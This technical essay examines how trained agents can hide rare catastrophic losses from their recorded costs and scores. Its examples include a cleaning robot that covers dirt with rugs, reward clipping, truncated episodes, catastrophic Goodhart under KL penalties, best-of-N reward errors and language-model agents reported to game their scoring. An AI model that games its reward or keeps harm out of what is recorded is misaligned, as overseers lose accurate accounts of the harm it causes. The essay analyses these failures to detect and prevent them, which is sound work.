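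The last step is to extrapolate. If s is the share of losses above u divided by the much smaller share that the designer cares about, then for ξ between 0 and 1

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) · (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

Suppose 200 of 2,000 episodes have losses above 5, and the designer wants the average of the worst 0.1%. A plain sample average would use two episodes, but the fit uses all 200. Here s is 100, so with σ = 2 the estimate is about 53 if ξ = 0.4 and only 26 if ξ = 0.2. With 200 excesses, the standard error of ξ is roughly 0.09, so the data would barely distinguish these two estimates.

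*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) builds this estimate into training. Its algorithm, POTPG, changes each policy parameter slightly, estimates the effect on CVaR, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves it. The algorithm picks the threshold by testing how well the Pareto distribution fits, and uses the plain sample average if no threshold gives a good fit.

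Davar and colleagues first tested POTPG on a policy with one parameter, using 2,000 outcomes per step to minimise the average of the worst 0.2%. The sample average therefore used only four observations per step. POTPG approached the best parameter faster than the sample average did, especially when the tail was heaviest. But the researchers had drawn the losses from a generalised Pareto distribution, so the extrapolation was exact, as they acknowledge.

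The second test of POTPG was a hedging problem with a more realistic price model, in which the agent chose how much of an option's risk to cancel by buying other, expensive options. The best share to cancel was about 60%, as estimated from simulations with a million price paths per setting. POTPG came closer to this than sample averaging did, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 paths per step than with 10,000. Neither method reached the exact optimum.

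### Extreme value methods with neural networks

Changing one parameter at a time is too slow for a neural network. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) made the fitted CVaR differentiable, so that the algorithm can calculate the effect of every parameter at once. They trained networks over 63 trading days to hedge a call option on a stock whose price occasionally jumps upwards. Two agents minimised the loss in the worst 0.1% of cases and differed only in how they estimated it.

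Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested both agents on 100,000 new price paths, and then on 3,000 paths where the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%. The table shows the agents' hedging errors (higher is worse).

| | All paths: sample average | All paths: extreme value | Extreme paths: sample average | Extreme paths: extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
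| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The agents performed almost equally overall, but the extreme value agent did much better on the extreme paths. It kept this advantage at every training size from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the advantage does not mean overall risk falls by as much. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods reached similar CVaRs after about 20 passes through the data.

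The two halves of the table are also hard to reconcile. The sample of all paths should include about 100 extreme ones, and about five of those should give the first agent an error above 49, some well above. Yet its largest error in that sample was only 50.09.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces an earlier actor-critic method called EVAC. One network chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the distribution of future returns. EVAC replaces the worst 4% of the critic's prediction with a generalised Pareto distribution fitted separately for each state and action.

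In the main tests, simulated robots risked a penalty on each step where they moved too fast, leaned too far or entered a hazard. They received the penalty on only 5% of those steps, or 3% in the last task. The table shows the share of steps on which trained agents took this risk, averaged over five agents per method.

| Task | EVAC | Three other risk-averse methods |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (speed) | 2.9% | 16.6–41.3% |
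| Hopper (angle) | 3.7% | 11.1–56.2% |
| Walker2d (angle) | 3.0% | 14.8–20.2% |
| Navigation, one large hazard | 0% | 10.9–18.3% |
| Navigation, several small hazards | 2.6% | 12.9–22.3% |

EVAC avoided the risk far more consistently. It also had the highest CVaR in every task, but in the three robot tasks its lead over the next-best method was within the variation between agents. On Walker2d it earned less than a third as much reward as the highest-earning method.

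The penalties were frequent compared with B's loss. If each step in the risky region has a 5% chance of a penalty, a robot that spends 100 steps there has less than a 1% chance of avoiding one, so every method had plenty of examples. When Somavaji NS and colleagues varied the penalty's frequency on HalfCheetah, EVAC's share of risky steps rose from 1.1% at a frequency of 10% to 6.4% at 3%. The 6.4% figure varied a lot between agents, but the rise is what we would expect if learning gets harder as losses get rarer. Changing the threshold had an even larger effect. Fitting the worst 10% of the critic's prediction instead of the worst 4% raised the share of risky steps from 2.9% to 35.2%.

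### Catastrophes with a separate cause

Extrapolation assumes that the rare loss is a more extreme version of the losses in the sample. This is reasonable for a car that follows too closely, because near misses and minor bumps show how likely a serious crash is. It is also reasonable for the jumps in Pérez Mendoza and Godin's market. Under their settings, about 2.5% of price paths contain a jump, so even the smallest training set included more than a thousand such paths.

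Nothing in B's ordinary episodes, however, resembles its loss. In a sample without a loss, every return is 1.2, so there are no excesses to fit. Davar and colleagues' method and its neural extension then both fall back on the sample average, which gives a CVaR of 1.2.

Adding ordinary variation to B's returns does not solve the problem. Suppose a tenth of them fall below 1.0, by 0.1 on average, and these shortfalls follow the ξ = 0 curve. The fitted tail puts the average of the worst 0.1% at about 0.44. If the loss of 10 still occurs once in 1,000 episodes for an unrelated reason, the true average is −10. Under the fitted curve, the probability of a return that low is less than 1 in 10^48. A goodness-of-fit test would not reject the curve, because it describes the observed returns very well.

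The theorem still holds in such a case. If the catastrophic losses varied smoothly in size, the excesses would approach the Pareto form once the threshold was high enough that only catastrophes exceeded it. But the method could fit that part of the tail only after observing many catastrophes.

Training can also favour policies whose risk the extrapolation underestimates. If a policy replaces moderate losses with a rarer, much larger one, its observed tail is thin and its estimated risk is low. The option trade that lowered VaR in the lognormal market does this. Its severe losses occur in about 0.8% of years, so a sample of 1,000 years would reveal them, but a trader could choose lower strikes to make them too rare to appear in the sample.

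An agent therefore needs information from outside its ordinary episodes to learn to avoid a separate catastrophe. A designer who knows that the road can ice over can add ice to the simulator and make it common in training. Davar and colleagues point out that this kind of sampling requires knowing which conditions produce the bad outcomes, and that the designer may not know this for complex systems, such as a large portfolio of unusual options.

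## Can losses be kept out of the recorded cost?

A loss can stay out of the recorded cost even if it happens during training and the risk measure would weight it correctly. For example, adding ice to a driving simulator teaches the agent nothing if each episode ends before the car hits anything. Because the penalty depends only on the recorded cost, an agent can keep it low either by avoiding harm or by causing harm that isn't recorded.

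### A robot that covers dirt with rugs

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a world in which a robot can do either. The world is a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. In each 40-step episode, the robot can move, vacuum up dirt, empty it into the bin or cover dirt with a rug. It can carry one unit at a time.

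A sensor counts the cells that look clean, including those under a rug. The reading starts at 20 and can rise to at most 24, because the bin's own cell never counts. The true objective is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin. The robot can raise the reading without putting any dirt in the bin, either by covering dirt or by picking up a unit and carrying it until the episode ends.

Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and the other always took it to the bin. Their final readings were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, but the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 units on average.

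Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, on changes in the sensor reading. A small bonus for moving towards dirt or the bin helped it to explore. After 500 episodes of training, the agent placed two rugs, delivered no dirt and ended with a reading of 23.

The fix was a cost signal that adds 1 for each rug placed and 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt at the end. Osei subtracted this cost from the training reward with a fixed weight λ of 2 and trained a new agent for 800 episodes. The new agent also had a final reading of 23, but it placed no rugs and delivered two of the four units.

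### Why the penalty worked

Every unit of dirt ends the episode in one of four ways:

| What happens to the dirt | Rise in sensor reading | Deliveries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, the rise in the reading equals the deliveries plus the cost. Adding up all four units gives Osei's identity:

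proxy = true + cost

Here the proxy is the total rise in the sensor reading over the episode, so if a designer caps the cost at K, the robot must deliver at least proxy − K units.

The identity also explains why the penalty works. It can be rearranged as true = proxy − cost, so with λ at 1 and no discounting, the penalised reward adds up to exactly the number of deliveries. Osei never gave the agent the true reward directly, but subtracting the cost signal from the proxy recovers it.

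This was possible because Osei already knew every exploit and could detect each one. The sensor could not detect dirt under a rug, but the cost signal counted every rug. If the robot could also sweep dirt into a gap that neither the sensor nor the cost signal covered, the reading would rise by 1 with no increase in the recorded cost. The identity would then fail, and a larger λ would not help. Osei notes that the identity depends on this environment's simple structure and may not hold elsewhere.

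The experiment is also weak evidence about how well such penalties work in training. Osei reports one trained agent of each kind, both on a single fixed layout. The second agent trained for longer, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level despite the penalty.

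Some of the figures also conflict. Osei says the second agent abandoned no dirt, but reports a cost of 1 for an episode without rugs, which means the agent picked up one unit and never delivered it. Both agents finished with a reading of 23, yet their proxy totals are 2 and 3, which cannot both be right on the same layout.

### Clipping large losses

Reward clipping can keep part of a loss out of the recorded cost even when the agent isn't adversarial. Many designers clip rewards by replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. This steadies training because a single extreme value can no longer cause a huge update.

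The table shows how different floors on returns affect policy B, which has a rare loss of 10, again with λ at 0.5. None of these floors affects policy A, so its CVaR stays at 0.6 and its score at 1.4.

| Floor on returns | B's 1% CVaR | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 1.23 |
| −6 | 0.48 | 1.43 |
| −4 | 0.68 | 1.53 |
| −1 | 0.98 | 1.69 |

With a floor of −1, B has both the higher average and the higher CVaR, so no penalty weight can put A ahead. B would get the same score if its bad episodes returned −1,000.

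Clipping each step's reward also gives the agent a reason to prefer sudden losses to gradual ones. If the floor is −1, a loss of 10 counts as 1 when it happens in a single step, but as 10 when it is spread evenly over ten steps.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note that researchers who train agents on Atari games clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. They consider this harmless in some cases, such as when the reward is not the true objective. But they warn that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

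Counting errors is an extreme form of clipping, because every error adds 1 however serious it is. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compares open language models with matched accuracy and finds 85 pairs whose errors clearly differ in their distribution of severity, as judged by human raters. It also finds that larger models make fewer errors but with a worse mix of severity. A penalty based on the error rate would miss both differences.

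### Losses that arrive too late

An episode can also end before the harm occurs. Suppose a factory agent trains in 30-day episodes, and skipping an inspection sometimes causes a breakdown 21 days later. Any breakdown caused by skipping an inspection after day 9 will happen after recording has stopped.

An agent that skips inspections on random days would have about 30% of its breakdowns recorded. One that learns to skip them only from day 10 onwards would have none recorded, although the real factory keeps running after day 30.

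Discounting gives later losses gradually less weight instead of cutting them off. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a loss of 100 that arrives 100 steps from now counts as 0.59. With γ at 0.99, it counts as about 37.

This weakens the penalty in Osei's gridworld, where γ is 0.95. If the robot picks up dirt at the first step, it gains 1. The penalty of 2 for still carrying that dirt comes 39 steps later, when it is discounted to about 0.27. The robot therefore still gains by picking up dirt and never delivering it, though it would gain more by delivering it. The penalty outweighs the gain only if the robot picks up the dirt with 13 or fewer steps remaining. This may be why the second agent left one unit undelivered, but poor exploration could also explain it.

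Ending an episode at the first failure also leaves later losses out of the recorded cost. If a robot knocks over a chemical tank and the episode stops, the recorded cost includes the fall but not the leak. Ending the episode can even reward failure. Suppose each step adds 1 to the recorded cost for energy use, 30 steps remain, and a crash adds 10 and ends the episode. Crashing immediately lowers the recorded cost by 20.

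Early termination also complicates Osei's proposed remedy of stopping the episode once the cost reaches K. The program adds the charge for undelivered dirt at the final step. If it does so only at step 40, an episode that stops earlier never includes the charge, and the identity fails. If it does so whenever the episode stops, a robot that is carrying dirt when it places its last permitted rug ends with a cost of K + 1.

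### How large the penalty must be

If the cost signal records only some losses, a larger penalty on those can make up for the rest. Suppose a risky policy gains an extra g per episode and causes a loss with probability p. Let r be the chance that the cost signal records a loss when it happens, and P the penalty for each recorded loss. On average, the policy then pays p · r · P per episode. For an agent that maximises its average score, the penalty deters the policy if

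P > g / (p · r)

If the gain g is 0.1, the probability p is 0.001 and r is 0.5, the penalty must exceed 200. These values of g and p are close to those of B relative to A.

| Share of losses recorded | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 0% | No penalty is enough |

In Osei's gridworld, covering dirt gains 1 and always adds to the cost, so the penalty outweighs the gain for any λ above 1. A CVaR penalty also lowers the threshold, because it gives rare losses extra weight. If the agent's return would otherwise be certain, a 1% CVaR penalty with λ at 0.5 lowers the threshold from 200 to about 6.

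The designer has to know p and r to use the formula, and r is especially hard to estimate because the log doesn't show how many losses went unrecorded. Clipping also limits P. If the maximum penalty is 1, p is 0.001 and r is 0.5, the penalty deters only policies that gain less than 0.0005 per episode.

The agent also has fewer penalties to learn from when losses go unrecorded. If the signal records only half of B's losses, the chance that 1,000 episodes contain no recorded loss rises from 37% to 61%.

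If the agent's behaviour affects r, the share of losses that are recorded, raising the penalty can backfire. Suppose a change in behaviour would cut r from 50% to 5%. With a penalty of 200, this would reduce the agent's average penalty by 0.09 per episode. With a penalty of 2,000, the reduction would be 0.9, giving the agent ten times as much incentive to avoid detection.

### When rare outputs earn too much reward

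A reward signal can also score rare outputs far too highly. Kwa and colleagues studied this problem in RLHF, where a language model trains on scores from a learned reward model. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the reward model's error.

To stop the language model from chasing these errors, developers usually penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

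D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs. Q(x) is the probability that the starting model produces output x, and P(x) is the probability that the trained model does. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. Each term is weighted by P(x), so an output that remains rare adds little to the total, even if the trained model produces it a million times as often as the starting model.

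Whether a model can exploit this depends on the tail of the reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero.

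The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the chance that the starting model's output scores above it. Now raise that chance to c/t for some constant c, without changing the relative frequency of outputs on either side of the threshold. Each high-scoring output earns more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. When t is large, the divergence is approximately

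(c/t) · log((c/t) / q)

For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises for any c, however large. The table shows the construction with c = 1 for a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, and a light one, where q = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New frequency of high scores | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
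| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

In every row, the average reward rises by at least about 1. In the heavy-tailed case, the model can get that increase with almost no penalty by making the high-scoring outputs rarer and more extreme.

If the extreme scores come from errors and the true value V is light-tailed, the policy's average true value ends up no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the average true value rise without limit.

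The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward would prevent the problem.

### The mirror image of a hidden loss

In catastrophic Goodhart, the reward signal greatly overvalues a rare output, while with a hidden tail loss it omits a rare harm. Both problems arise because an event can be too rare to affect most episodes but large enough to dominate an average.

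Clipping rewards at a maximum limits how much a model can gain from an overrated output, but clipping them at a minimum hides the size of any loss below that minimum.

The same theorem applies to losses with the sign reversed. If the starting model's true losses are heavy-tailed, some policies have a KL divergence from that model close to zero and an arbitrarily large average loss. A KL penalty therefore does not guarantee that a trained model's rare losses stay close to those of the model it started from.

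A different measure of drift can close this gap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large increases in an output's probability. In the heavy-tailed example with t at 1,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9, compared with 0.013 for KL. It rises to about 9.2 when t is 10,000, so making the outputs rarer no longer lowers the penalty.

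They prove that limiting this divergence limits the average reward for a family of distributions that includes some heavy tails. In their experiments, limiting it also kept the trained model's reward closer to the true reward than limiting KL did. But they created the heavy tails themselves or produced them by attacking the reward model, so the experiments don't show how often such tails occur in ordinary use.

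### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails in their scores. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, but its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search every possible string, so more extreme scores may exist.

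Later measurements are mixed and use different definitions. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tails for 500 prompts and found a range from light to heavy. But it scaled the scores to between 0 and 1, and it uses "heavy" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. A bounded score cannot have the kind of tail in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so these results don't conflict with the earlier ones.

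More direct evidence comes from best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N should help if high scores reflect quality, but it can hurt if they reflect scoring errors. When N is 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of the score distribution nearly half the time.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, for 65 combinations. In six of these, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer. In the worst case, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

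In these data, the spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting where limiting N would help, but checking whether high-scoring answers were correct predicted it very well. Tests based only on the shape of the scores, including those of Kwa and colleagues, are therefore less reassuring.

Gui and colleagues also prove that a defect confined to a small share δ of the highest scores has little effect until N reaches about 1/δ. Their data, with 32 answers per prompt, therefore provide little evidence about a defect in the top 1 in 1,000 scores.

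Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) looked much further into the tail in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, using six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of maths and programming problems. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers varied more.

Under those conditions, wrong answers eventually take the top scores, even if both groups follow a normal distribution, which has light tails. Let μ be the average score and σ the standard deviation, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

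N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This gives about 22 answers for one reward model's scores on school maths problems, and at least billions for another's. So light tails are not enough to make high scores trustworthy if the size of the error depends on whether the answer is correct. The favourable theorem for light tails excludes this case by assuming that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice.

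Yano and colleagues' results also show how an overall average can hide a decline. With one reward model, raising N from 32 to 8,192 increased accuracy across all problems from 33% to 39%, but on the problems where selection eventually backfired, accuracy fell from 16% to 5%. The researchers identified those problems by their results, which partly explains the size of the drop.

### Language-model agents and their scores

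Best-of-N selection chooses among finished answers. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can also exploit how they are scored. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported agents that earned credit for tasks they had not done as intended.

These reports support the general concern that agents find gaps between a score and its purpose, but they are not evidence of hidden tail losses. An agent that exploits its scoring fails at the task in the same episode, so a careful check of that episode can expose it. A policy with tail risk would pass the same check in nearly every episode because its large losses are rare.

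Evidence of a hidden tail loss would have to show that a policy causes rare, severe harm, that its score leaves out most of that harm, and that the omission improves the score. The experiments on the cleaning robot and on best-of-N selection do not test this. Osei's first agent never delivered any dirt, so its failure was constant rather than rare. Gui and colleagues and Yano and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, so their results do not separate harmless mistakes from disastrous ones.

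## Can past results separate a safe policy from one with a hidden tail?

Past results can separate a safe policy from one with a hidden tail only if the record is long enough that the risky policy would probably have incurred a tail loss. Until then, both can have the same record. The same problem arises in finance, where investors often choose fund managers by their returns without knowing how the managers earned them.

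Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, asked how well a manager with no skill could imitate a skilled one. They measure each year's result as an excess factor x, which is 1.10 if the fund beats a benchmark such as government bonds by 10%. An unskilled manager's factor averages at most 1. Their theorem says that such a manager, whom they call a mimic, can reproduce any series of factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, none below 1, with probability at least

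1 / (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T)

### How the mimic copies a record

The mimic sells options, as Lo's simulated fund did, but in exactly the quantity that produces the target return. Suppose the fund holds w and the target factor is x. Each option pays the buyer 1 if a share index ends below a strike, and nothing otherwise. Let v be its price, ignoring interest over its short life. The mimic sells q options, where q is the number that the fund could just afford to pay out on:

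w + v · q = q, so q = w / (1 − v)

The mimic also picks the strike so that v = 1 − 1/x, which makes q equal to x · w. If the index stays above the strike, the options expire worthless and the fund holds the target, x · w. If it ends below the strike, the fund pays out everything it has.

For example, to turn $100 into $110, the mimic sells 110 options at about 9.1 cents each. This brings in $10, so the fund holds $110 and will later owe either nothing or $110.

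The price v is the risk-neutral probability that the option pays out. Shares return more than the safe rate on average, so the true probability is no higher than v. The fund therefore survives each year with probability at least 1 − v = 1/x, and multiplying the yearly probabilities gives the theorem. When the benchmark itself fluctuates, the mimic uses options that pay in units of the benchmark, and the rest of the proof is similar.

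A fund that beats its benchmark by 10% a year for ten years ends up worth 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, times as much as the same money invested in the benchmark. A mimic can match this record with probability 1/2.59, or 38.6%.

| Excess return per year | Mimic's chance of matching it for ten years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90.5% |
| 5% | 61.4% |
| 10% | 38.6% |
| 20% | 16.2% |
| 50% | 1.7% |

A very good record is therefore evidence of skill. If a manager's excess factor averages at most 1, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of multiplying the fund by K relative to the benchmark is at most 1/K, so no unskilled manager can do better than the table. But an ordinary good record is only weak evidence. If nine in ten managers are mimics who copy the 10% record, ten years of that record raise the probability that a given manager is skilled from 10% to only 22%.

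Foster and Young add that the mimic need not be dishonest. A manager who sincerely believes in a lucky strategy exposes investors to the same losses. They cite a 2004 study by Agarwal and Naik, which found that the payoffs of many share-based hedge funds resemble those from selling put options, but note that this does not prove the managers chose such a strategy knowingly.

### Pay schemes that fail to deter the mimic

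Most hedge funds charge a management fee of 1% to 2% of the fund's value and a bonus, usually 20% of the gain above some benchmark. Suppose a $100 million fund charges a 2% fee and a 20% bonus, the safe rate is 5%, and the mimic copies the 10% record. Foster and Young calculate that the mimic's expected fees over ten years exceed $40 million. Until the crash, the mimic also attracts new investors as fast as the skilled manager does.

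They then examined four proposed remedies. The first is a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. The mimic's fund, invested in government bonds, reaches a new peak every year until it crashes, so the mimic never loses a bonus because of the rule.

Paying the bonus only at the end of the ten years is more effective, but still not enough. In the example, the mimic receives a final bonus of $43.3 million if the fund survives. Foster and Young call this the bonus's expected value, but the fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving, so the expected bonus is about $16.7 million. That is still a large reward for no skill, and the mimic also collects management fees while the fund runs.

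An equity stake requirement makes managers keep some of their own money in the fund. But the mimic's strategy matches the benchmark on average, so the stake has the same expected value as if the money were in bonds. The fees from other investors are then pure profit. A mimic can also cancel the stake's risk with private trades.

All of this assumes the mimic cares only about expected earnings, but a cautious person might avoid a strategy that is likely to end in ruin. Foster and Young answer that a cautious mimic could start several funds under separate names, each using an independent version of the strategy, and earn close to the expected amount.

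### Why a penalty keeps out both managers

The fourth remedy is to fine the manager for poor results. To make the fine enforceable, the manager must put the largest possible fine in escrow, where the money earns only the safe rate.

Measure all money relative to the safe asset, per dollar initially in the fund. Let K be the compounded excess factor, φ the total fee for achieving it, and δ the escrow. A skilled manager who accepts the contract ends with δ + φ. One who declines it can invest the escrow money privately and end with δ · K. The skilled manager therefore accepts only if

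φ > δ · (K − 1)

The mimic earns φ with probability 1/K and loses δ otherwise, and so accepts only if

φ/K > δ · (1 − 1/K)

Multiplying both sides by K gives φ > δ · (K − 1), which is the skilled manager's condition. Any escrow large enough to keep out the mimic therefore keeps out the skilled manager too.

If the fee is 20% of the excess, φ is 0.2 · (K − 1), and both managers accept when the escrow is below 20% of the fund. With K at 2.59, the gains from accepting are as follows.

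| Escrow, as a share of the fund | Skilled manager's gain | Mimic's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.159 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.159 | −0.061 |

The escrow deters the skilled manager because it ties up money that, on a strong assumption, would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.59. If the skilled manager's method worked only with a large fund, the escrow money might earn no more than the safe rate elsewhere. A large escrow would then cost the skilled manager nothing and deter only the mimic. Letting the manager invest the escrow in the fund would also remove the cost, but it would turn the escrow into an equity stake, which does not deter the mimic.

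*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) extends the result to any pay scheme based only on past returns. It contrasts these schemes with performance measures, some of which managers cannot manipulate. According to the paper, postponed bonuses and clawbacks, which take back earlier pay after a loss, can work only if investors also see the manager's positions and strategy.

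### What carries over to trained agents

Foster and Young discuss only fund managers, so applying their results to trained agents is an inference, but the statistical problem is the same. Consider a safe policy that always returns 1.2 and a policy B that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10 in each episode and otherwise returns 1.2. B has a 37% chance of showing no loss in 1,000 episodes. A designer who initially thinks the two policies equally likely should therefore be only 73% confident, after 1,000 episodes without a loss, that the policy is the safe one. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 2,900 such episodes, or 2.9 million if B's loss occurs once in a million episodes.

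Impressive results are weaker evidence for an agent than for a fund manager, because an agent can cause harm far greater than anything it has gained. The mimic's fund can lose only what it holds, so to earn an extra 10% a year, the mimic must accept about a 9% chance of ruin each year. Suppose an agent gains an extra 0.1 per episode in exchange for a rare loss that cancels the gain on average. The loss could be about 100 at odds of 1 in 1,000, or about 100,000 at odds of 1 in a million. In the second case, the agent has a 99.9% chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without a loss.

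The penalty result does not carry over directly to an agent in training, because it relies on a manager who can decline the contract and on a fine that cannot exceed the escrow. The agent can't decline, and the designer can set the penalty as high as necessary. If the safe policy and B are both available, a penalty on recorded losses lowers only B's score. This works only if the loss occurs in training and the cost signal records it. Clipping the penalty would also limit it, as the escrow limits the fine.

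Some agents can decline by doing nothing. Suppose the safest useful policy earns a reward of 1 per episode and causes an accident in 1 episode in 10,000. If the accident penalty exceeds 10,000, the agent scores better by staying idle. The penalty argument may also apply to companies that deploy agents, because a company can refuse to offer a product and cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers must reveal more about their strategies and risks, since their records are not enough. Designers have one advantage over investors, which is that they can rerun an agent as often as necessary and search for conditions in which it fails.

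### Scoring a forecast of the returns

A designer could also ask for a forecast of the whole distribution of returns and compare it with the actual returns. Agents trained with EVAC, for example, already make such forecasts.

A scoring rule gives a forecast F a number S(F, y) after the outcome y, and lower is better here. Write S(F, G) for the average score of F when outcomes follow the distribution G. The rule is proper if, for every F and G,

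S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G)

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better average score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

A widely used example is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to a return of x or less. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between F(x) and the outcome over all x, counting the outcome as 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. On average, a wrong forecast scores worse than the truth by

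∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

Suppose the returns come from policy B and the forecast puts every return at 1.2. The forecast and true cumulative distributions differ by 0.001 between −10 and 1.2, so leaving out the catastrophe adds 11.2 × 0.001², or 0.0000112, to the expected CRPS. A forecast that gets the catastrophe right but puts the ordinary return at 1.19 adds about 0.01. The CRPS therefore penalises an error of 0.01 in the ordinary return about 900 times as heavily as a missing catastrophe.

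Different scores can rank the same errors very differently. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares five invented models that each predict a curve. One was always 0.1 too high. Another was exactly right except on about 7% of inputs, where it was off by 2. The model with rare, large errors came first when the score averaged the errors raised to the power 0.2, but fourth when the score used squared errors, which put the slightly biased model first.

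But training on a score does not guarantee a good result on it. In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned a prediction model called TabPFN on various scores, and the version trained on a given score often did not perform best on it.

### Why no proper score can guarantee the right tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that every proper scoring rule with finite average scores shares this weakness of the CRPS. A forecast with the wrong tail can come as close as desired to the best average score. Taillardat and colleagues had already shown this for versions of the CRPS that give extra weight to extreme outcomes.

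The proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the truth and H a distribution with a heavier tail, meaning that far enough out, extreme outcomes are vastly more likely under H than under G. The false forecast gives H a small weight λ:

F_λ = (1 − λ) · G + λ · H

An average over F_λ is a weighted average over G and H, so

(1 − λ) · S(F_λ, G) = S(F_λ, F_λ) − λ · S(F_λ, H)

Because the rule is proper, S(F_λ, F_λ) is at most S(G, F_λ), and S(F_λ, H) is at least S(H, H). Substituting these and rearranging gives

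S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · (S(G, H) − S(H, H))

The last bracket does not depend on λ, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. But for any positive λ, H dominates the mixture far enough into the tail, so the forecast's tail remains wrong.

This theorem concerns a forecast whose tail is heavier than the truth, whereas a hidden loss makes the forecast's tail too light. The same reasoning covers that case. If F_λ is the truth and the forecaster reports G, then

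S(G, F_λ) − S(F_λ, F_λ) ≤ λ · (S(G, H) − S(H, H))

The loss from leaving out a catastrophe with probability λ is therefore at most λ times a fixed number. For a designer, the expected harm is λ times the size of the catastrophe, which may be far larger.

The bound is useless if the fixed number is infinite. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, so it is infinite if the forecast ruled the outcome out. A forecaster can easily avoid an infinite score by giving the loss a tiny probability. If B's loss occurs once in 1,000 episodes and the forecaster says once in a million, its score is on average only about 0.006 per episode worse than an honest forecaster's. In every episode without a loss, its score is slightly better.

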